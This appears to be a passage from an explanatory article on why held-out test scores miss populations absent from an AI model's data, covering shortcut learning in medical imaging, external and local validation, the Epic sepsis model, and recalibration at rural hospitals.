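# Evaluating an AI system for people missing from both its training and its test data

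## Why a held-out test set misses the same people as the training set

An AI system that makes predictions about people learns from records of earlier cases. A model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, for instance, learns from thousands of old X-rays, each labeled with whether the patient had the disease. Its developers then test it on other X-rays from the same collection and report how often it was right. The people in those records are the source population, and the people on whom clinics will use the system are the target population. The two often differ because large hospitals with digital archives supply most of the records, while the system may be used in rural clinics, in other countries, or on kinds of patients those hospitals seldom treat.

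An absent population is a group of people who will encounter the system but have no cases in its training or test data. A good test score gives no information about such a group because of how developers make test sets.

### What a test score estimates

Developers usually divide a collection of cases into three parts. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on the training set. Developers use the tuning set (often called the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They use the held-out test set only to measure performance. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, put 70% of the patients from two hospital systems into training, 10% into tuning and 20% into testing. They assigned whole patients rather than single images, so that no patient's X-rays appeared in more than one set.

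Testing on a randomly held-out set detects overfitting. The network in that study had nearly seven million parameters, enough to memorise peculiarities of individual images, and a model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on new patients. The test misses failures on people outside the collection, because a random split gives the test set the same mixture of people as the training set.

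Suppose the source population consists of groups with shares p₁, p₂, …, and the model's error rates on them are e₁, e₂, …. As the test set grows, the measured error approaches p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …, the average error over the source population. A group with a share of zero adds nothing to that sum, whatever its error rate.

Besides plain error, medical studies usually report other measures, including sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the threshold at which a risk score counts as a flag, and lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination without a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5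 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. Statisticians usually check this by fitting a line to the log-odds of the outcome:

log-odds(outcome) = a + b × log-odds(predicted risk)

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept a, which analysts estimate with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. An intercept of −0.7 means the true odds are about half the predicted odds. A model can have an excellent AUC and poor calibration, because doubling everyone's predicted odds doesn't change their ranking. Each of these measures is also an average over the people in the test set.

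### Absent, too few, or unrecorded

The complaint that a dataset "under-represents" some group can describe three situations, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the data contain no cases from the group, so no reanalysis of the same records can reveal the system's error rate for that group. Statistical methods that give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of patient cannot help either, because they need at least some patients of every kind, a condition known as overlap.

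Sometimes the test set includes a group but has too few of its members to measure the model's error rate reliably. If a model makes no mistakes on ten people from a group, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. Zech and colleagues had the same problem at one of their hospital systems, where only 39 of 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia and their model caught 38 of them. The confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 86.5% to 99.9%, which is consistent with missing anywhere from one pneumonia patient in a thousand to more than one in eight. Testing on more cases from the group would narrow that range.

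In other datasets the group is present, perhaps in large numbers, but nobody recorded who belongs to it. Researchers call this hidden stratification. The standard example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to find drains instead of collapsed lungs. It will then fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard image network on data they had assembled so that three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis agreed, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on those where they disagreed.

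A single overall score would have blended those two numbers. The public X-ray collection that Kina and Petersen used does not record drains, so they had to train a second model to label them. Recalibrating each group separately then brought both scores to 0.73, but this correction works only if someone knows whether each new patient has a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which credits the drain example to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, describes a way to recover an unrecorded group. A language model rates how relevant each of 120 image features seems to the disease, and the least relevant features stand in for the missing label. Any such method needs the group's images to be in the data, so it cannot recover a population that is absent.

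### The arithmetic of absence

Let s be the share of the target population missing from the data, e the error rate among everyone else, and d the unknown error rate among the missing people. The overall error rate is then (1 − s)e + sd. Since d can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall error rate is between (1 − s)e and (1 − s)e + s.

If a system has a measured error rate of 5% and 18% of its target population is missing from the data, its error rate across the whole population could be anywhere from 4.1% (0.82 × 5%), if it makes no errors on the missing people, to 22.1% (4.1% plus 18 points), if it is wrong about all of them. The error rate for the missing people alone could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

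A bigger test set does little about this. With 1,000 test cases from the source, sampling error leaves e uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, and the interval for overall error runs from roughly 3.0% to 23.2%. With 100,000 cases, it runs from 4.0% to 22.2%. Testing a hundred times as many cases narrows the interval from about twenty points to eighteen, and adding more source patients won't remove the remaining eighteen.

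If we assume that the absent group's error is at most three times everyone else's, the upper bound falls from 22.1% to 6.8%. That assumption may be sensible, but the source data can't confirm it. We also can't get s from the source data, so someone has to find it by counting the people who will encounter the system.

### Three hospital systems and a misleading score

Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 how a model can come to depend on where its patients were treated, and how a held-out test set can give it a higher score for doing so. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% in the NIH images and 1.0% in the Indiana images. They trained one model on NIH images, one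 on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with data from the NIH and Mount Sinai who followed the usual procedure would have pooled the two datasets, held out a fifth of the patients for testing and reported an AUC of 0.931. In Indiana, the same model's AUC was 0.815. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity fell even more, from 70.6% on the pooled test set to 23.0% in Indiana, where the model would have flagged more than three quarters of the patients without pneumonia.

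The 0.931 is also higher than the model's score at either of the hospitals that make up the test set. This can happen because an AUC compares every positive case with every negative one, including those from different hospitals. In the pooled test set, about 73% of these pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Roughly 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, and 2% match an NIH patient with pneumonia against a Mount Sinai patient without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore orders 73% of the pairs correctly, ties on 25% and gets 2% wrong, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

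The published scores imply that the pooled model ordered about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, but only 80.5% and 73.3% of the pairs within each hospital. The single-hospital models did about as well on their own hospitals' patients (80.2% and 75.0%). Pooling therefore barely changed how well the model distinguished sick from healthy patients within a hospital, but it allowed the model to score higher by identifying which hospital a patient came from.

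However, the pooled model also had the highest score at Indiana. With 39 pneumonia cases there, the intervals are wide (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled model, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai model), and the pooled model had more training images. The natural data therefore cannot separate the benefit of more images from the effect of the hospital difference. Zech and colleagues separated the two experimentally by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, all with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

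| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had the same rate, the pooled test score predicted performance in Indiana well. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the test score rose by as much as 16 points. The Indiana score fell in all four unbalanced sets, though the small number of Indiana cases makes the size of the fall uncertain.

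The model could do this because signs of the hospital appear all over an X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Some clues were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right. But in a sample of NIH images, most regions of the picture were each enough to identify the source. The network also distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% against 32.8%), so a hospital that trains and tests a model only on its own patients still has this problem.

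Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the collection but has no necessary connection with the disease. Held-out cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases, so the cue works just as well on them and raises the test score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of tissue slides that are pinkish from one hospital and more purple from another. If one hospital mainly screens healthy people and the other treats cancer, a model can score well by relying on the colour.

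Calibration also suffered when Zech and colleagues applied a model across hospitals, with slopes ranging from 0.047 to 10.4. Labelling may account for some of the gap between the hospitals, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues said they could not fully identify the other causes of the hospital effects.

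The first models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were an extreme case of this problem. Many teams took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a model could classify every image by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, recorded an AUC of 1.00 on held-out cases from familiar sources and 0.38 on cases from new ones. To try to remove this cue, they then took both classes from the same Spanish region, but a gap remained, with an AUC of 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones.

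### Whether current imaging models still take the shortcut

These were small networks by today's standards. Many newer systems build on foundation models, large networks that developers train once on a huge stock of images and then adapt to particular tasks. On the evidence so far, the added size and variety have not removed the information that makes the habit possible. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten foundation models for tissue slides, using 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, the study took the 50 patches that the model represented most similarly and compared how many shared its cancer type with how many shared its medical centre. In nine of the ten models, more shared the medical centre. A simple classifier using the output of one of the models,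 Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to identify a hospital from a model's internal features does not prove that the model's diagnoses depend on it. This distinction matters in a mammography study, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, in which Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) could tell three collections of breast images apart almost perfectly. When they added cancer cases from two outside collections to the training data of a Canadian screening programme, the AUC on that programme's own patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. They attribute the fall largely to the model learning to recognise the source of the images. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's score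 of about 0.65 on a mixed test set in which every outside image was abnormal, because a model that had learned the source should have scored close to 1. The outside cases clearly did harm, but perhaps for some other reason, such as showing larger and more obvious tumours.

De Jong and colleagues have more direct evidence of reliance on the hospital. They looked at the patches that had led a nearest-neighbour classifier to name the wrong cancer. If the hospital made no difference, one in five of those misleading patches would have come from the same hospital as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches did. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses everything in the representation, though, and a better-designed one might ignore the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports one such attempt, in which a filter on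 a pathology model's features cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579 and lowered disease prediction performance by only two points.

Shortcuts don't have to involve hospitals. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy chest X-rays. Every model they tested, including two foundation models, also raised its estimate for other diseases. Part of that rise may have been justified, because the edited images often showed an enlarged heart that wasn't part of the requested edit.

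*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that models trained on more than 150,000 X-rays from one collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 AUC points on two others. This is weaker evidence about a district clinic abroad, because a single training source has no differences between hospitals for a model to exploit, and all three collections come from large American institutions. For tuberculosis, by contrast, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports a network that was nearly perfect on its held-out split but much worse on two outside groups of patients.

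Whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue seems to depend mainly on how strongly that cue predicts the disease in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found the same gradient that Zech and colleagues had produced deliberately. Techniques for suppressing a shortcut made little difference when the correlation was moderate, but raised AUC by about 5 to 10 points when 95% of the patients with the cue had the disease. Developers can often estimate that correlation for the hospitals in their data, but not for people missing from the data. For those people, they have to look for evidence elsewhere or decide how to act without it.

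There are five main proposals. Researchers who study clinical prediction models tend to ask for external validation, which means testing the finished model at sites that supplied none of its training data. Hospital teams that have seen a model's accuracy change from one ward to the next more often insist on local validation at every site that uses it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to estimate performance in a new population before anyone there has recorded outcomes. Regulators and advocates of model cards (short documents that describe a model's purpose and the people its developers tested it on) prefer to limit use to the groups in the test data. Developers, and some health officials in places with few doctors, more often favour releasing the system and monitoring it closely, because patients may get no diagnosis at all while the system is being tested.

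## Testing the system at other sites before release

The case for external validation comes mainly from medical statisticians, among them Gary Collins at Oxford, Richard Riley at Birmingham and Ben Van Calster at Leuven. It begins with the point that a random split is a weak test because the two parts of a large dataset differ only by chance, as Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. Hospitals rarely use a model only in the place its training data came from. They use it years later, in other regions, on patients referred by other doctors. Old records from those places often contain the information the model needs and each patient's outcome, so researchers can run the model on them and count its mistakes before anyone's treatment depends on the model's predictions.

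*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this kind. Collins and Altman had applied two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to the records of 1.1 million women in the UK. The Framingham score predicted only 3% too many cases in total, but it overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for women aged 70 to 74, and the two errors nearly cancelled. A newer score, QRISK2, was accurate in every age group.

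For absent populations, the important claim in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) is that the more external tests a model passes, the more likely it is to be useful in untested settings too, though with "no guarantee". How much more likely depends on which sites researchers test and how much the results differ between them.

### Temporal, geographic and leave-one-site-out validation

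In temporal validation, the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients but from a later period. Researchers apply the unchanged model to the later patients and compare its predictions with the outcomes. This can reveal changes in treatment, the mix of patients or how staff record data. It can't reveal that a model depends on a hospital's scanners or wards, because the later patients pass through the same ones. The test data also still exclude people who never go to those hospitals.

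Geographic validation tests a model on patients from other hospitals, regions or countries. The Indiana test that exposed the pneumonia model's shortcut is an example. Researchers can also choose a different kind of setting, such as trying a hospital model in general practice. One new site gives only one result, so researchers can't tell from the Indiana score alone whether Indiana is typical.

Developers who have data from several sites can get a result for each of them through internal-external validation, which works as follows:

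1. Set aside all the patients from one site.
2. Build a model from scratch on the other sites, repeating every step, including the choice of predictors.
3. Test that model on the site set aside, and record its AUC and calibration.
4. Do the same for each of the other sites in turn.
5. Build the final model on the data from all the sites.

The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, did this with 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. Collins and colleagues report that the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 across regions. This suggests that performance is consistent between regions, but each region supplied thousands of patients, so its AUC could be an average over hospitals that differ a good deal. The method also tests a series of slightly different models rather than the final one, and rebuilding a large neural network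 once per site can take too much computation.

### From the tested sites to an untested one

Random-effects meta-analysis can use results from several sites to forecast performance at a new one. It assumes that each site has its own true performance and that these true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Analysts estimate the between-site variance, τ², from how much more the results vary than they would from sampling error alone. They then average the results, weighting each by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is that result's standard error.

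There are two intervals to report. The confidence interval shows how precisely the analysts know the average, and the prediction interval shows where the true performance at a new site is likely to fall:

95% confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × SE

95% prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sites minus two, and it allows for the difficulty of estimating τ from only a few sites. The prediction interval is wider because it accounts for how far a new site may be from the average, as well as for uncertainty about the average itself.

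Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Its developers tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 19% of whom had a clot. Calibration is measured by dividing the number of cases expected from the model's predictions by the number observed (E/O), which should give 1. The average E/O was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32, so calibration was excellent on average.

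Analysts work with the logarithm of this ratio, so that predicting twice as many cases as occur counts as an error of the same size as predicting half as many. The log of 1.02 is 0.02. The published intervals imply an SE of about 0.13 and a τ of about 0.42, and t for 12 studies is 2.23. The prediction interval on the log scale is therefore

0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.42² + 0.13²) = 0.02 ± 0.98

Converted back to ratios, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.72, as in the paper. In a new setting where 19% of patients have a clot, the model's average predicted risk could be as low as 7% or as high as 52%. The prediction interval for the AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.73. Riley and colleagues judged the model inadequate, even though its calibration was nearly perfect on average.

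Other models vary less between sites. Riley and colleagues also analysed QRISK2's results at 364 general practices, where the average AUC was 0.83. The confidence interval for that average was narrow (0.826 to 0.833), and the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88. A new practice that resembled these 364 could reasonably expect the score to rank its patients well.

### Whether a rural clinic belongs to the same family

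That proviso determines what we can learn about absent populations from external validation. The formula holds only if nobody had a reason beforehand to expect the system to do better or worse at the new site than at the tested ones. Otherwise, the forecast should be centred on μ + δ instead of μ, where δ is the effect of being a different kind of site. Results from the tested sites can be used to estimate μ and τ but not δ, because the tested sites include none of the new kind, which is the same failure of overlap as before but with sites missing instead of patients.

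If all the tested sites are large teaching hospitals, a small rural clinic can't plausibly be treated as another sample from the same population of sites. Its patients arrive by a different route, which can change how common a disease is among them. For example, doctors use the Wells score to rule out deep vein thrombosis in low-risk patients. Among the hospital outpatients used to develop the score, only 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. Riley and colleagues report that the figure was 12% in primary care, because doctors there selected and defined suspected cases differently. Tests at more hospital outpatient clinics would not have revealed this. A rural clinic may also lack equipment, or have to send blood samples away and wait for the results.

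It is also hard to guess which kind of site a model will do better at. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. A recent sepsis model, by contrast, scored lowest at the most specialised hospitals.

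Developers could include small rural clinics among the test sites. Riley and colleagues advise developers with data from hundreds of practices or hospitals to hold back at least 20 of them, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of populations and settings. With several rural clinics in the set, analysts could estimate δ instead of assuming it is zero. But small clinics see few patients, and a common rule of thumb is to test on at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. If 19% of suspected cases are clots, a clinic needs about 530 suspected cases to find 100, which would take five years at two a week. Several clinics could pool their patients, but the pooled figure would not show any differences between them.

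### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation of a commercial system tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

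In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

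Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. External validation often changes the outcome definition as well as the patients, so a lower score alone doesn't show which change caused the drop.

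Later tests showed that the model's performance varied by site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 results for the first version of the model, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 and an average of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Applying the formula above to those results gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.78. The model might therefore do no better than chance at the next hospital, or it might match the lower end of Epic's claim. This interval is probably too narrow, because nine of the results come from a single hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

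Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had done this extra training (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
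| Type of site | One specialist academic centre | One specialist academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

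The first version's AUC on the same encounters ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the second is a clear improvement. The second version also did better at the community and safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist centres, perhaps because more of the patients at those hospitals already had sepsis when they arrived, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. These results don't show that the model is safe for a rural hospital. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and a hospital without a fast laboratory would have more patients without one. Epic also recommends at least 35,000 encounters for the extra local training, which would take seven years to collect at a hospital with 5,000 a year. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study provides no evidence about hospitals that can't. By August 2025, 731 hospitals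 were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### How often anyone does it

The Epic model has had far more outside scrutiny than most models. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for papers on machine learning from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% reported external validation. Their search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it will have missed tests that appear only in the body of a paper, and some of the other 96.3% may not have presented a model at all. External validation is becoming more common, since 232 of the 239 papers that reported it were from the last five years of the period.

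A low rate of external validation in papers that introduce a model is not a problem in itself. Collins and colleagues think developers should usually put all their data into building the model and leave external validation to later studies, preferably by independent researchers. They criticise journals that demand an external test in the first paper, because developers can satisfy the demand with whatever small dataset is convenient. But researchers seldom do these later studies. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues tracked 109 papers published between 1995 and 2020 that introduced a model. According to their conference poster, researchers had externally validated only about one in six of the models after the first publication.

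Independent tests are rarer still. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, a review of 380 newly developed models, found that 103 had been externally validated, all by their own developers. Among 103 models for the consequences of diabetes in pregnancy, *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* counted 12 with external validation. Nine of those tests used later patients from the same centre, who are the least likely to include kinds of people missing from the original data. External validation is more common in some fields. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026) reports a rate of 46%, although a few popular models account for most of the tests. Published results probably also overstate how well models perform, because developers have little reason to publish poor results.

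### Why no model is validated once and for all

Even the advocates of external validation deny that a model can pass it for good. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons.

Patient populations differ, even between hospitals with the same admission criteria. A model for predicting COVID-19 deaths, tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, had an average AUC of 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. Sometimes the AUC falls only because the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank. A test of 104 cardiovascular models found a median AUC of 0.64, down from 0.76 in the data used to develop them, and greater similarity among the new patients explained about a third of the fall.

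Measurements differ too. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what the term covered. More careful measurement at a new site can make predictions worse, because the developers fitted the model to cruder measurements.

Finally, populations and measurements change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who watched only that measure would have missed the growing overestimate. Using a model can also make its predictions wrong, as when doctors act on a warning and save a patient who was predicted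 to die.

Repeated validation is still useful, and Van Calster and colleagues want more of it. For the thrombosis model, the same amount of variation across only five studies would have given a prediction interval for E/O from about 0.23 to 4.5. Twelve studies narrowed it to between 0.38 and 2.72, and fifty would narrow it to between 0.43 and 2.4. Even an unlimited number would leave an interval from 0.45 to 2.3, because more testing can measure the real differences between sites but not remove them.

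Changing the model can remove some of the differences in performance between sites. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer survival model whose calibration slope had a prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58 across eight countries. When researchers re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the interval narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08. But this required outcome data from every country, and there are none for an absent population. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, call external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the setting where it was developed, but repeat that no tool is ever "fully validated". Van Calster and colleagues recommend a further study at each new location before a model is used there, and Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, would base any broader claim on such local tests.

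## Testing the system at every place it is used

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. This would help with populations missing from the original data, because anyone who already attends the hospital can appear in the test, and the hospital doesn't have to assume that its patients resemble those elsewhere. But the hospitals whose patients differ most from the source population are often small and have few patients to test on.

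### The case against relying on outside data

Youssef and colleagues write that researchers often choose an external dataset because it is available, not because it reflects the places where hospitals will use the model. Vendors then sell the same model to many kinds of hospitals across many regions, and most of those buyers can learn little from good results on one or two datasets.

Many models also use data on how a hospital delivers care, such as length of stay. Youssef and colleagues call these operational inputs. A ten-day stay may be a sign of serious illness at one hospital and of a shortage of nursing-home beds at another, so a model fitted at the first will make mistakes at the second. Youssef and colleagues think such a model will not work everywhere, and perhaps should not. They would want to know how a readmission predictor could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.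 A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, and evaluators can't learn that from another hospital's records.

These are good reasons to add local tests but weaker reasons to drop external ones. A hospital's own result is little help in predicting how the system will perform at the next hospital. A buyer choosing between three models will want to know how each did elsewhere before spending months on a trial. Published external tests also save hundreds of hospitals from discovering separately that a model is poor.

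### From old records to a silent trial

The procedure that Youssef and colleagues describe comes from machine learning operations, the discipline of testing, monitoring and retraining models in use. In a hospital it has four steps:

1. Run the unchanged model on the hospital's past cases and compare its predictions with the outcomes.
2. Run the model on current patients in a silent trial, which means recording its output but hiding it from staff.
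3. Use the data from the silent trial to adjust the model to the hospital.
4. Put the model into use, and repeat the test at intervals.

A silent trial can catch problems that are hard to see in old records. A past record may contain both a blood result and a diagnosis code, even if the result arrived hours after the model would have needed it and a clerk entered the code after discharge. A hospital without usable records can start with the silent trial, as one project did with a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients.

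Once a hospital adjusts the model using cases from the silent trial, those cases become training data, and a fair test requires new ones. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the model, because they never see its output. Youssef and colleagues say local validation can assess that response, but a hospital can do this only after launch, when treatment prompted by the model may already be changing patients' outcomes.

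They add that even a small amount of local data, collected over a short period, can be valuable for the adjustment. Results from three hospitals in Tennessee give some idea of how much data is too little.

### A readmission model at three Tennessee hospitals

In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a network with one urban academic medical centre and two hospitals in mostly rural areas. The network uses the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. Its inputs include length of stay and earlier emergency visits, so Youssef and colleagues would not expect it to work equally well everywhere.

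Brown and colleagues kept the index unchanged and corrected its predicted risks with a fitted calibration line with intercept a and slope b. They estimated a and b from one year's admissions and checked the corrected predictions on the next year's, using data from 2021 to 2024. They used Riley's sample-size guidelines to find how many admissions a reliable estimate would need.

| | Urban hospital | Larger rural hospital | Smaller rural hospital |
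|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the index | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Admissions needed for recalibration | 14,244 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Admissions available, yearly average | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |
| Years needed at the 2024 rate | 0.3 | 3.5 | 9.7 |

The urban hospital had about three times the admissions it needed. After correction on the hospital's own data, the predictions were close to ideal, with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 1.05. The two rural hospitals had 19% and 6% of the admissions they needed. They could combine several years of admissions, but the smaller one would need almost ten years' worth, and by then the oldest cases might not reflect current care.

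Brown and colleagues tried four corrections at the rural hospitals. The line fitted at the urban hospital left predictions worse calibrated at both rural hospitals than at the urban one. A line fitted to all three hospitals' admissions gave almost the same result, because the urban hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the admissions each year and every admission counts equally in the fit. Suppose the predicted odds should be halved (an intercept of −0.7) at the smaller rural hospital, which has about 2.5% of the admissions, and left unchanged at the other two. The pooled intercept would then be about −0.02, which would lower the smaller hospital's odds by 2% instead of 50%.

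Lines fitted to each rural hospital's own admissions came closer to the ideal, but the results varied more. The last correction used oversampling, which draws the same admissions repeatedly to reach the required number. This worked at the larger rural hospital, where each admission appeared about five times on average, but not at the smaller one, where each appeared about 17 times. Brown and colleagues suspect that so much repetition caused overfitting.

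The copies probably had little effect on either result. A line fitted to 17 copies of 905 admissions is nearly the same as a line fitted to the 905, just as copying every number in a list 17 times leaves its average unchanged. More likely, about 3,200 real admissions were nearly enough to estimate a and b, and about 900 were not.

Recalibration could not have made the index useful at the smaller hospital, because it does not change how the index ranks patients, and the AUC there was only 0.56. A perfectly calibrated version would have given nearly everyone there the same predicted risk.

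### Measuring a model takes fewer patients than correcting it

Brown and colleagues note that the same minimum sample applies to validation. A hospital needs that many cases to estimate the calibration slope precisely, but it can answer simpler questions with far fewer.

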